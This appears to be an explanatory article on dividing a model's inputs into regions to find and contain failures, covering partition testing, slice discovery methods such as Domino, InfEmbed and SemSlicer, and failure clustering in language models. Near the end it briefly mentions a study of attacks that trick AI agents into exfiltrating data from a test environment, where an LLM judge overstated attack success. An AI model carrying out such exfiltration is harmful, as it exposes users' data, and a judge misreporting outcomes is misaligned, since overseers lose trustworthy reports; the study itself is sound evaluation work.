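# Partitioning a model's input space to localize and contain its failures

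## What it means to divide a model's inputs into regions

Input partitioning is a family of methods in machine learning and software testing that divide a system's possible inputs into regions and treat each region separately. Engineers use it to find where a model fails, since an average error rate can hide a group of inputs on which the model is wrong half the time. They also use it to correct such a failure without changing the model's behavior on other inputs. The methods range from tables of error rates by user group to mathematical proofs about small networks. Any change made for one region has to stay there, which is hard to ensure in a large language model.

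Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. The chatbot gets about 1.8% of questions wrong overall, which the pharmacy may find tolerable, but it gets 40% of questions about children's doses wrong. The pharmacy would want to know this and to correct those answers without changing the ones about adult doses and opening hours.

### Inputs, weights and hidden states

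An input is whatever a model receives for one use, such as a photograph or a typed question together with the conversation before it. The input space is the set of all possible inputs. For a language model, it contains every text that fits within the model's length limit. There are too many of these texts to list, so any division of them has to use a rule or some measure of similarity.

A model turns an input into an output by arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that stay the same from one input to the next. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary* defines them as numerical parameters that help determine a model's outputs. A neural network does the arithmetic in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In an example from Google's *Machine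 Learning Glossary*, a unit's sum is −2.0, the sigmoid function turns this into about 0.12, and the next layer receives 0.12. A hidden state is the list of all the numbers that one layer produces this way for one input.

An embedding is also a list of numbers, which represents a word, an image or a longer text. The distance between two embeddings reflects how similar the two items are, as Google's *Embeddings* explains. Many methods therefore divide embeddings or hidden states into regions, rather than raw text. Two questions about children's doses may have embeddings that are close together even if they share almost no words. Closeness is evidence that two inputs have similar meanings, but the model may still fail on them for different reasons.

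Training sets a model's weights. As Google describes it, the system makes predictions for a batch of examples, compares them with the right answers, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Fine-tuning continues this process on a model that already works, usually with far fewer examples, to change its behaviour on some kind of task. *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object* (2026) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a less compute-intensive variant that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to the network.

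In both variants the change is present for every input. An ordinary network uses the same weights for a question about a child's dose and a question about opening hours, so training on one can alter the answer to the other. Most problems with local corrections come from this sharing of weights. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because only a few of their many sub-networks process each piece of text.

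### Regions, fixes and gates

A region is a set of inputs, or of internal representations of inputs, that a method treats as one unit. A partition is a set of regions that do not overlap and together include every input. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, insisted on this strict definition because their calculations depend on it, and they noted that many practical schemes do not meet it. A tester can fix an overlap by making it a separate region, but the new regions often lack the plain meaning of the old ones.

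A slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property, such as questions about children's doses, and on which someone measures the model's error rate separately. Slices seldom form a partition, because a question can concern a child's dose and also be in Spanish, and many inputs belong to no named slice. People who know the application define some slices, and algorithms find others by searching for clusters of errors. The inputs in a region need not share a describable property. Certain repair methods use linear regions, which are sets of inputs on which a network computes one simple formula, and these rarely correspond to anything a person would name.

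A fix is any change meant to correct a failure, whether to the weights, to an added module or to the choice of model. A fix has locality if it leaves behaviour unchanged outside its intended region; papers on editing language models also call this specificity. A side effect is a change in behaviour outside that region. Locality requires the outputs themselves to stay the same, so an unchanged error rate does not establish it. If a fix breaks fifty answers about adult doses and repairs fifty others, the error rate is unchanged, but a hundred customers get a different answer.

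A gate is a component that determines, for each input, whether a fix or another model applies.

Finding a failure and containing a fix require different information. An analyst looking for failures works afterwards, on a sample of inputs with known correct answers, and can use those answers to define a slice, such as "questions where the correct reply was to see a doctor". A gate has to work while the customer waits, before anyone knows the correct reply. A slice can therefore describe a failure perfectly and still be useless as the basis for a gate, because identifying its members requires the correct answers.

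### The failure rate as a weighted sum

When regions form a partition, a model's overall error rate is a weighted sum over them:

total error = Σ (share of traffic in the region × error rate in the region)

Traffic means the inputs that users actually send. If questions about children's doses make up 2% of the chatbot's traffic and have a 40% error rate, and everything else has a 1% error rate, the total error rate is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0178, or 1.78%. These questions account for about 45% of the errors. The sum counts some errors twice if regions overlap and misses some if they leave gaps.

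In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) used this sum to estimate error rates. They demonstrated the method on inputs that are points in a square, which they divided into 250 × 250 cells, or 62,500 in total. Each cell was small enough that a single answer should be right throughout. They estimated the model's error in each cell by sampling, then weighted it by the cell's share of traffic. A cube would need more than 15 million cells at the same spacing, and a photograph has a dimension for every pixel. The paper lists scale among the method's difficulties.

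For language models, coarser regions are the practical choice. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides tasks by subject, such as law and coding, and then divides subjects further, such as coding into Python and C++. It applies the weighted sum at both levels. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) extends the approach to workflows that combine several AI agents, with regions based on features that predict difficulty, such as task type and available evidence.

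The same model can have different error rates for different users, because the share of inputs that falls in each region depends on the user. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If four-fifths of a user's questions were like the easier set and the rest were like the harder set, about 84% of the answers would be correct, compared with about 62% if the proportions were reversed.

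The sum also shows which regions are worth fixing. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. This calculation treats all failures as equally bad, but a wrong dose for an infant matters more than a wrong closing time. A pharmacy may therefore reasonably spend most of its effort on a region that contributes little to the total.

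Small regions are also hard to measure. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about twenty on children's doses. If eight of the twenty answers were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues reduce this uncertainty by combining evidence from related regions, so that they use results on C++ to help estimate the error rate on Python. This helps only if the model tends to do well or badly on both.

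### A gated fix, worked through

Call the original model f, the corrected one h, and the gate g, where g(x) = 1 means that the gate fires on input x. The combined system f′ is:

f′(x) = h(x) if g(x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise

Where the gate stays off, the output is unchanged, so side effects can arise only where the gate fires outside the region.

Suppose the pharmacy obtains a corrected model that is wrong on only 5% of questions about children's doses. The gate fires on 90% of those questions. It also wrongly fires on 3% of all other questions, where the corrected model has an error rate of 4%, compared with 1% for the original. Assume that the questions the gate misses are no harder than the ones it catches. The traffic then falls into four groups, depending on whether a question is about children's doses and whether the gate fires.

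| Inputs | Share of traffic | Model that answers | Error rate | Contribution to total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the region, gate fires | 1.80% | h | 5% | 0.0900% |
| In the region, gate misses | 0.20% | f | 40% | 0.0800% |
| Outside, gate fires wrongly | 2.94% | h | 4% | 0.1176% |
| Outside, gate stays off | 95.06% | f | 1% | 0.9506% |
| All inputs | 100% | | | 1.2382% |

Total error falls from 1.78% to about 1.24%. Of the remaining error, missed inputs account for 0.08 percentage points and wrong firings for about 0.12. Some of these errors would occur even with a perfect gate, which would reduce total error to 1.08%. Misses cause 0.07 points of the gap between 1.08% and 1.24%, and wrong firings cause nearly 0.09.

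The gate's 3% rate of wrong firing does more damage here than its 10% rate of misses, because the rest of the traffic is 49 times the size of the region. About 62% of the questions that reach the corrected model are not about children's doses. Firing wrongly on 21% of other traffic would erase the gain. If the pharmacy dropped the gate and used the corrected model for everything, total error would rise to 4.02%, more than double the starting figure, even though the fix works well on the failure it was meant for.

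The assumption about missed questions is generous, because a gate tends to miss unusual phrasings and the original model may do worse on those too. If the original model failed on every question the gate missed, those questions alone would contribute 0.2 points.

### What software testers learned about partitions

Software testers divided inputs into regions decades before anyone did it for language models. In partition testing, a tester uses the specification or the code to sort a program's possible inputs into classes, then runs a few tests from each class. Random testing draws the same total number of tests from the whole input space and ignores the classes.

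Partition testing would need only one test per class if every class were homogeneous, which in Hamlet and Taylor's usage means that its members all succeed or all fail. Real classes seldom are. When Hamlet and Taylor varied an earlier simulation by Duran and Ntafos, random testing was at least 80% as likely as partition testing to expose a failure in every case they tried. In further models, partition testing did clearly better only where the classes concentrated tests on inputs likely to fail. They concluded that a few classes with error rates far above the average are more useful than many uniform classes with ordinary error rates. The same advice could apply to choosing slices of a model's inputs.

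*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) formally compares partition testing with random testing. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) summarises the result: partition testing can do better or worse than random testing, depending on whether the classes group the failing inputs together. If a fraction θ of all inputs fail, n random tests expose at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. For partition testing, the probability is 1 − Π(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ, where θᵢ is the failure rate in class i, nᵢ is the number of tests in that class, and Π denotes the product over all classes.

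If ten of 1,000 inputs fail, ten random tests have a 9.6% chance of finding at least one failure. Splitting the inputs into a class of 100 and a class of 900, and running five random tests in each, raises that chance to 41% if all ten failures lie in the small class but lowers it to 5.4% if they all lie in the large one.

Testers can avoid the bad case by making the number of tests in each class proportional to the size of the class. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, proved that partition testing then does at least as well as random testing. In the example, this means one test in the small class and nine in the large one, and the chance of finding a failure is 10% or just under 9.6%, depending on where the failures are. Chen and colleagues report a later proof that no other allocation guarantees this for every program. The benefit is modest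 in practice. In an experiment with published programs, a refined version with one test in each of many equal classes beat random testing by 7.5% on average.

Later results are somewhat more favorable to partitions. Gutjahr (1999) showed that they compare better when the tester is uncertain about failure rates beforehand, as is usual. *PSALM* (2025) extends the proportional guarantee to metamorphic testing, which checks whether several outputs are consistent with one another and so does not need a known correct answer for each.

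None of this makes a partition useful if it ignores where the failures are. If a model's errors are spread evenly over its inputs, every region has about the average error rate, and no region is a better target for a fix than any other.

### Three questions to ask of every method

A region drawn around a known failure may not match the real failure. Hamlet and Taylor compared drawing partitions around a known fault to shooting an arrow first and painting the target where it lands. The chatbot's trouble with children's doses might really be trouble calculating a dose from body weight. A fix for children would then leave the same mistake in place for a frail adult.

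The gate may fail to recognise when a request belongs to the region, because customers phrase one request in many ways and models can be very sensitive to form. Zhao cites tests in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model from Meta, shifted by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A gate that is itself a learned model may be no less sensitive, and its accuracy on the phrasings its designers thought of is weak evidence of its accuracy on others.

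When a gate sends inputs to a separate corrected model, how often the gate fires wrongly determines how far the fix spreads outside its region. No formula can determine this when the fix changes shared weights. Someone has to compare the model's behaviour before and after the fix on inputs it was never meant to affect, and they can only check a sample of those inputs.

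## Finding the groups of inputs on which a classifier fails

Engineers have to find a failing region before they can fix it. The pharmacy in the earlier example knew that its chatbot struggled with children's doses, but engineers often have only a set of wrong answers and don't know what the inputs have in common. Slice discovery is the automated search for groups of inputs that share some feature and on which a model fails. Researchers have developed it mainly on classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, because it is easy to tell whether a classifier's answer is right. Free-form answers from language models need extra steps, which the next section covers.

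### The problem stated formally

A slice discovery method starts from a trained classifier f and a set of labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is an input and y is its correct label. It returns slicing functions ψ₁, …, ψ_K. Each slicing function takes an example and outputs 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 if it does not. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, require every slice to satisfy:

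average loss where ψⱼ = 1 > average loss over all examples + ε

The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. The user chooses the margin ε. The slice should also be as coherent as possible, so that a person can name the property its members share.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares a slice with the examples outside it instead of with the average. The choice matters for large slices, because the gap between a slice and the average is only (1 − s) times the gap between the slice and the rest, where s is the slice's share of the data. A slice that contains half the data and has an error rate 20 points above the other half is only 10 points above the average, so the same threshold could flag it when it is compared with the other half but miss it when it is compared with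 the average.

The labelled examples should be ones the classifier did not see in training. Large networks fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to sort into groups.

Some methods assign every example to exactly one slice, while others return overlapping slices or only the worst one. Many slicing functions also use the correct label y, so they cannot serve as gates.

### Searching over known attributes

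When each example has recorded attributes, such as a person's gender and occupation, a program can search combinations of them for groups on which the model fails. Slice Finder, introduced in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), looks for large groups, or slices, that a person can understand immediately. It measures each slice by its effect size, the normalised difference in loss between the slice and the rest of the data. In an example with census data, a model was less accurate for men than for women. People in professional-specialty jobs had about the same average loss as men but a much smaller effect size, because the effect size also depends on the model's loss on everyone else.

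A program that tests 1,000 harmless slices at the usual 5% significance level will flag about 50 of them by chance, so the search has to allow for this. Slice Finder therefore uses statistical tests to decide which slices are problematic, according to *AutoSlicer* (2022).

The number of combinations is another obstacle. With 20 attributes that have five possible values each, there are 142,500 slices that combine three attributes. SliceLine (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) makes this search manageable by expressing it as matrix operations and skipping most of the candidates. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes the steps. The program starts with every slice defined by a single condition, such as "gender is male", and discards those below a minimum size. It scores the rest on a weighted combination of size and error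 and keeps a list of the worst. It then updates the list with pairs of conditions, such as "gender is male and the person is at least 90% hidden from view", and continues adding conditions up to a limit that the user sets.

Discarding small slices saves work because adding a condition can never make a slice larger. If too few examples satisfy "gender is male", every slice that adds a condition to it is also too small, so the program can skip them all. The program couldn't skip slices this way based on error rates alone, because adding a condition can raise or lower the error rate.

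Both methods need someone to have recorded the right attributes, which is rare for photographs and free text. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some of these models rely on seeing a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition, and often miss collapsed lungs in patients who do not have one yet. If hospital records have no field for whether a chest drain is visible, no search over recorded attributes can find this slice.

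When such attributes are missing, people tend to settle for slices that are easy to compute. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a platform for sharing evaluation results. Almost all the slices came from existing labels or from properties a short program could calculate, such as text length.

### Domino: clustering without recorded attributes

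Domino replaces recorded attributes with embeddings. It first converts each image into an embedding with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP's embeddings are cross-modal, meaning that images and text share the same space, so a photo of a snowy road lies close to the words "snowy road". For X-rays and recordings of brain activity, Eyuboglu and colleagues used similar models trained on medical data and the accompanying reports.

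Next, Domino sorts the examples with a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping clusters and estimates the position and spread of each. An ordinary mixture model would use only the embeddings and would group images by subject, whether or not the classifier got them right. Domino fits the clusters to the correct labels and the classifier's predictions as well. It chooses the clusters that maximise:

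Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here Sⱼ is cluster j, zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ is its correct label and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction. Within each cluster, the embeddings follow a normal distribution, and the labels and predictions each follow a categorical distribution. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions influence the clusters. At γ = 0, the clusters depend only on visual similarity. As γ grows, they come to resemble the cells of a confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of correct label and predicted label.

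Suppose a classifier has learned to detect birds from photos in which most birds appear against the sky, and it now reports birds in photos of empty sky. These photos have similar embeddings, the same correct label ("no bird") and the same prediction ("bird"), so a cluster that contains them fits all three. Domino returns the clusters in which labels and predictions disagree most.

Finally, Domino describes each cluster in words. It averages the embeddings of the cluster's members and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class, so that the description does not just repeat the class name. It then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest phrase.

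To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings in which they knew which subgroup it should find. They altered datasets by making a subgroup rare, making a label correlate with something irrelevant, or giving a subgroup wrong labels. Domino correctly identified 36% of these subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In about 35% of settings, its first description of the subgroup was the exact name or a synonym.

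On slices caused by a misleading correlation, the simpler method of sorting examples into the cells of the confusion matrix beat Domino's mixture model. For trained classifiers, CLIP embeddings were no better than embeddings from a model trained on images alone. CLIP embeddings did better only when the classifier's predictions were simulated to ensure that the planted slice was its only coherent weakness. A real classifier may have other weaknesses, so a method that misses the planted slice might have found a different genuine one.

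The team's main measure, precision-at-10, is the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that belong to the planted slice. A method can get a perfect score while missing hundreds of the planted slice's other members. Ten good examples may be enough to understand a failure, but fixing it requires knowing where the slice ends.

### What later methods change

Several later methods keep the general approach but define similarity differently. PlaneSpot clusters examples by the classifier's own final-layer hidden states and its confidence in its predictions. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, which favours large clusters.

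InfEmbed changes the meaning of coherence. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, call a slice coherent if its errors have the same root cause, even if a person would struggle to name what the inputs share. They look for causes in the training data. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test example z would change if the model had trained without a particular training example z′:

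influence(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z changes with a small change in each weight, and H is a matrix of second derivatives that corrects for the curvature of the loss. InfEmbed treats two test errors as having a similar cause if the same training examples helped or harmed both. Comparing every test example with every training example would produce a very long list of numbers for each test example, so InfEmbed compresses each list to about 100 numbers and groups similar ones with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means assigns each example to exactly one slice, so the slices partition the test set.

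For a classifier's last layer alone, the similarity of two examples is the product of two terms, one measuring how close their hidden states are and the other whether the classifier's errors on them point in the same direction. The method therefore groups examples by their errors without tuning a setting like Domino's γ.

Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino on the same 1,235 settings, divided into nine combinations of data type and failure type. InfEmbed had higher precision in eight of them, including rare slices in natural images, where it scored 0.65 and Domino scored 0.40. Both methods were also tested on SpotCheck, a synthetic test with weaknesses planted in models that detect squares in images. InfEmbed found 91% of the weaknesses and a third method, PlaneSpot, found 85%, but 15% of InfEmbed's discoveries were false, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's.

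Yu and colleagues kept the idea that members of a slice should resemble one another but proposed a new way to measure this resemblance. They link each example to its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, then compute the average number of links per member that stay inside the slice, which they call manifold compactness. A long, curved group can score well even if its ends are far apart, as long as each member has close neighbours within the group.

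Compactness, a measure of a group's coherence, was tested on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos with recorded attributes. Blond men should form a more coherent group than blond people in general, and their compactness was higher. But their variance, a more familiar measure of spread, was also higher (39.6 versus 36.2), so judged by variance they would wrongly appear less coherent.

MCSD searches directly for the set of examples, up to a maximum size, that best combines high loss with high compactness. On 886 benchmark settings, its precision-at-10 was 47% for correlation slices (36% for Domino), 61% for rare slices (53%) and 61% for slices with wrong labels (52%). MCSD also came first on compactness, but that is weak evidence in its favour because it optimises partly for compactness. Since it needs only the loss on each example, it also works on models other than classifiers. For a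 model that locates pedestrians in driving scenes, it returned a slice of photos taken at night.

These scores are not comparable across papers. On rare slices in natural images, Domino scored 0.40 in Wang and colleagues' tests but 0.53 in Yu and colleagues' tests, which used fewer settings.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes every image before forming slices, the reverse of Domino's order. It uses a GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as "object visibility" and "background clutter". The model then assigns each image a value for every attribute. This produces the kind of attribute table that Slice Finder and SliceLine need, so HiBug2 can search it in much the same way, skipping any slice with fewer than ten images. Its search was about 510 times faster than brute force for combinations of four attributes.

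Every slice that HiBug2 returns has a description by construction, but it returns a great many slices. For ResNet18, a small image classifier, on five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 slices with accuracy at least 20 points below average. For one model that estimates human poses, it found 11,357. These slices overlap heavily, so their shares of the total error cannot be added together.

Chance probably accounts for some of these slices. If a classifier is right on 78% of images, a random group of ten has about a 5% chance of containing five or fewer correct answers, which is enough to fall 20 points below average. A search that examines tens of thousands of small groups would produce many such slices even if the classifier had no particular weakness.

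*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of human-named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake in the background", and then choose a label from those predictions alone. It collects the examples that the model gets wrong and finds the concepts that most affect the model's answers by switching each concept on or off and recording how the answer changes. It then clusters the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts. To explain a cluster, it repeats the switching and lists the concepts that most affect whether an example belongs to the cluster.

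In tests on four datasets with known weaknesses, using two ways of training the concept model, CB-SLICE had the highest average precision-at-10 in seven of eight comparisons. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, it scored 0.83 with one type of training, and Domino scored 0.62. In the eighth comparison, on a set of cat and dog photos called MetaShift, an older clustering method called GEORGE matched it. CB-SLICE requires an engineer to train a concept bottleneck model, which needs labels for all the relevant concepts.

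### A test with human users

All these benchmarks check whether a method can recover a weakness that researchers planted. In practice, a person looks at a slice, forms a hypothesis about what the model gets wrong, and acts on it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tests whether those hypotheses are correct.

The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photos and chose airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli for the study. For each kind of object, they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four random samples of photos in which the model had missed the object, for a total of 60 slices. The participants were 15 computer science students with some background in machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, with 20 photos per slice and a red border around every error, and did not know which method had produced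 them. For every slice, participants described a group they thought the model did badly on, marked the photos that fitted the description, and rated how hard the description was to write. Three people saw each slice, which produced 180 hypotheses.

To check each hypothesis, the researchers then used CLIP to rank photos of the same kind of object by similarity to the description. They went through the top results by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. They found at least 15 matching photos for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and set the others aside. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on the matching photos than on a comparison sample of the same object.

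By this standard, 70 of the 136 hypotheses (51%) were correct. The rate was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

The percentages also depend on the method of checking. CLIP tends to favour clear, typical photos, which are easier for the model, so the team tried two other comparisons.

| How Johnson and colleagues checked the hypotheses | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
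|---|---|---|---|
| Matching photos against a sample that CLIP retrieved for the object's name | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Matching photos against all photos of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Photos that match the description better than the object's name, against all photos of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The three methods rank in the same order throughout, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than any single percentage. The checks also used the same pool of photos that the algorithms had searched, so some of the errors that led to a hypothesis could have helped to confirm it. The true rates may therefore be lower.

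A slice's coherence was a poor guide to whether a participant's hypothesis about it was correct. Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and on average about 13 of the 20 photos fitted their descriptions, compared with about nine for random errors. But the number of photos that fitted had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about slices from the two algorithms.

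Participants also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and each gave a different one for 30%. The same slice may therefore lead to quite different repairs depending on who looks at it.

This was a small study of one model and one simple task, with students as participants. Doctors looking at X-rays might do better because they know what to look for. Even so, the result is a serious problem for any method that treats coherence as a sign of success, including newer methods.

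### How a search can make a sound group look weak

Johnson and colleagues suggest an explanation for the weak link between coherence and correctness. A slice discovery algorithm looks for groups with many errors, and it can produce one by taking a group on which the model does no worse than usual, selecting the failures, and leaving out most of the successes.

Suppose a self-driving car's model looks for the stop sign in each of 1,000 photos and misses 100 signs. Snow appears in 200 of the photos, and the model misses 20 of the signs in those, so its error rate is 10% with or without snow. An algorithm then returns a slice of 20 snowy photos in which the model missed 15 signs.

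| Group | Photos | Missed signs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photos | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| All photos with snow | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| The slice that the algorithm returned | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Photos with snow that it left out | 180 | 5 | 2.8% |

An engineer who looks at this slice will wrongly conclude that the model fails in snow, because the slice is coherent (its description fits all 20 photos) and its error rate is more than seven times the average. The company might then spend months collecting photos of snowy roads, or delay its launch in cold regions, without any benefit.

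The 15 failures may well have something else in common, such as snow stuck to the sign. The classifier would then have a real weakness, but a much narrower one than "snow". Or the failures may share nothing relevant, and the algorithm found a region of the embedding space where errors happened to cluster. Looking more carefully at the 20 photos cannot settle this, because the evidence is in the 180 photos the engineer never saw.

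Some methods, such as CB-SLICE, cluster only the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Every slice they produce therefore has an error rate of 100%, which cannot show how often the classifier fails on the wider group.

### Rebuilding the whole slice

An engineer can treat a slice as a hypothesis and test it by writing down the property its members seem to share, gathering every example that has it, including those the model got right, and measuring the error rate again.

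The hard part is gathering the examples, and Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer to do this. In their example, an engineer suspects that a toxic-comment classifier makes too many mistakes on comments about Muslims. A search for the words "Muslim" and "Islam" would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. The engineer instead types the criterion into SemSlicer, which turns it into a yes-or-no question for a language model. In the best fully automatic version, a strong model answers the question for eight examples, and a smaller, cheaper model uses those answers as a guide to label the entire dataset.

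Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 known slices from four text datasets. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of true members that the program found with the share of its selections that were true members. The average F1 was about 72% for the best automatic version and 76% when a person helped write the question. Labelling 6,000 comments for one slice cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

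These slices were imperfect but good enough to detect weaknesses. In the original data, seven of the 26 slices had significantly lower accuracy than average. SemSlicer's versions revealed all seven, with one false alarm. Some of SemSlicer's apparent mistakes may also be mistakes in the reference labels. The researchers read 40 comments that SemSlicer had included in a slice but the reference labels had not, and judged that 24 did belong.

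A rebuilt slice can also show that the criterion was wrong. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher wanted texts about unequal power between men and women, and a second attempt with that criterion was more useful.

Rebuilding the slice and using fresh data solve different problems. In the stop sign example, the engineer could discover the mistake from the original 1,000 photos by counting all 200 with snow. But if a program searches thousands of complete groups and reports the worst, some will have high error rates by chance. Counting the same examples again will give the same result, so only new examples can reveal this. SemSlicer can label recent data from real users as easily as an old test set, although Yang and colleagues tested its accuracy on existing datasets.

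To reveal a failure, fresh data has to include inputs that cause it. If nobody has photographed stop signs in snow, no method can measure how well the model classifies them.

### Shared error is not shared cause

A slice that passes these tests shows that the model has a higher error rate on inputs with a certain property. This is enough to warn users or decide where to collect more data. It doesn't show that the property causes the errors, and the right fix depends on the cause.

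In one slice of failures on the Waterbirds dataset, Konforti and colleagues' models misclassified land birds on water backgrounds and also wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labelled as medium-sized in the dataset are water birds, and the combination of medium size and a lake background never occurs with a land bird. Researchers usually describe the dataset's weakness as land birds on water backgrounds, but the models classified about 80% of these photos correctly. Fixing only the reliance on background would leave the size error in place.

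A classifier can also fail on several inputs for the same reason even when they share no property that a person would think of. In an image classifier that Wang and colleagues studied, InfEmbed returned a slice that mixed vine snakes with analog clocks. The training images that most harmed the model's predictions on this slice all contained a clock hand, which is long and thin like a snake. A method that groups images by subject would have split these errors into two unrelated slices. InfEmbed identifies the harmful training images, but a person still has to work out which feature of those images caused the errors.

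Sometimes a classifier seems to fail on a group of inputs because their labels are wrong. In a set of news articles, InfEmbed found a slice of 139 stories on which a classifier was right only 3% of the time. Most were labeled "science and technology", but the classifier had predicted "business". The stories were about companies such as Google and Intel, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the labels may be wrong. If so, training the model to match them could make it worse.

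In other cases, models fail because the task itself is hard. Chen, Zhao and Xu compared the worst tenth of slices across four models that detect cars and pedestrians and found an average overlap of 86%, so replacing one of these models with another would do little to reduce failures on those slices. Among three models that classified bears, the overlap was only 31%, which suggests that many of their failures come from how each model was trained.

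One can test a suspected cause of failure by trying to correct it. Chen, Zhao and Xu added about 500 training images that matched their bear classifier's worst slices, and its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding the same number of random images raised it to 81.7%. Targeting the slices therefore helped, but almost two-thirds of the gain came from having more data of any kind. Both figures are averages over a whole test set, so one cannot tell from them whether the extra training changed the classifier's answers on bears it already recognised.

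## Finding failure regions in language models

Domino and similar methods need a correct label for every input so that a program can check whether the model was wrong. Open-ended text has no such labels. A chatbot can phrase a correct answer about a child's dose in many ways, so a person or another model has to judge each answer, and the judge can be wrong too. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) studied attacks that try to trick AI agents into sending data out of a test environment. For one type of attack, a language model acting as judge reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent, but the environment recorded no network commands. The agents had described the malicious script without running it.

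A prompt can also belong to many groups. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) drew 500 trial questions from social media, lists of known failures and elementary exams. A single question in a broad category often combined several skills, so the paper replaced the broad categories with 23 narrower ones.

The failure may also lie in one step of the answer, whatever the topic of the question. When the pharmacy's chatbot gets a child's dose wrong, it may have converted pounds to kilograms incorrectly, multiplied incorrectly, or left out the daily maximum, and each error needs a different fix.

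### Tasks that the same models fail

Saban groups tasks by which models fail them, since when the same models fail two tasks, the failures may have a common cause. It starts with 2,664 tasks in maths, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following, with results from 18 models, and keeps the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models failed.

FailureScope combines an embedding of each task's text with a list of the task's 18 pass-or-fail results, giving most of the weight to the results. It then groups the tasks with a clustering algorithm that can leave outliers unassigned. This produced 25 clusters and left out 3% of the tasks. About 87% of the clusters contained tasks from more than one benchmark.

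The silhouette score measures how clearly such clusters are separated. For one task, let a be the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the task is well inside its cluster, 0 means it is on a boundary, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster. The average for FailureScope was 0.119, and a task with that score is only about 12% closer to its own cluster than to the next one. The regions are therefore poorly separated, and many tasks could reasonably go in either of two. When Saban repeated the clustering, he got 23 clusters instead of 25.

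Clusters based only on the text scored 0.09 and left out 45% of the tasks, while clusters based only on the results scored 0.21 and left out 20%. Saban concludes that knowing which models fail a task is more informative than the task's text. The scores are not strictly comparable, because each uses its own distance measure, and sets of 18 pass-or-fail results form tight clusters more easily than long text embeddings do.

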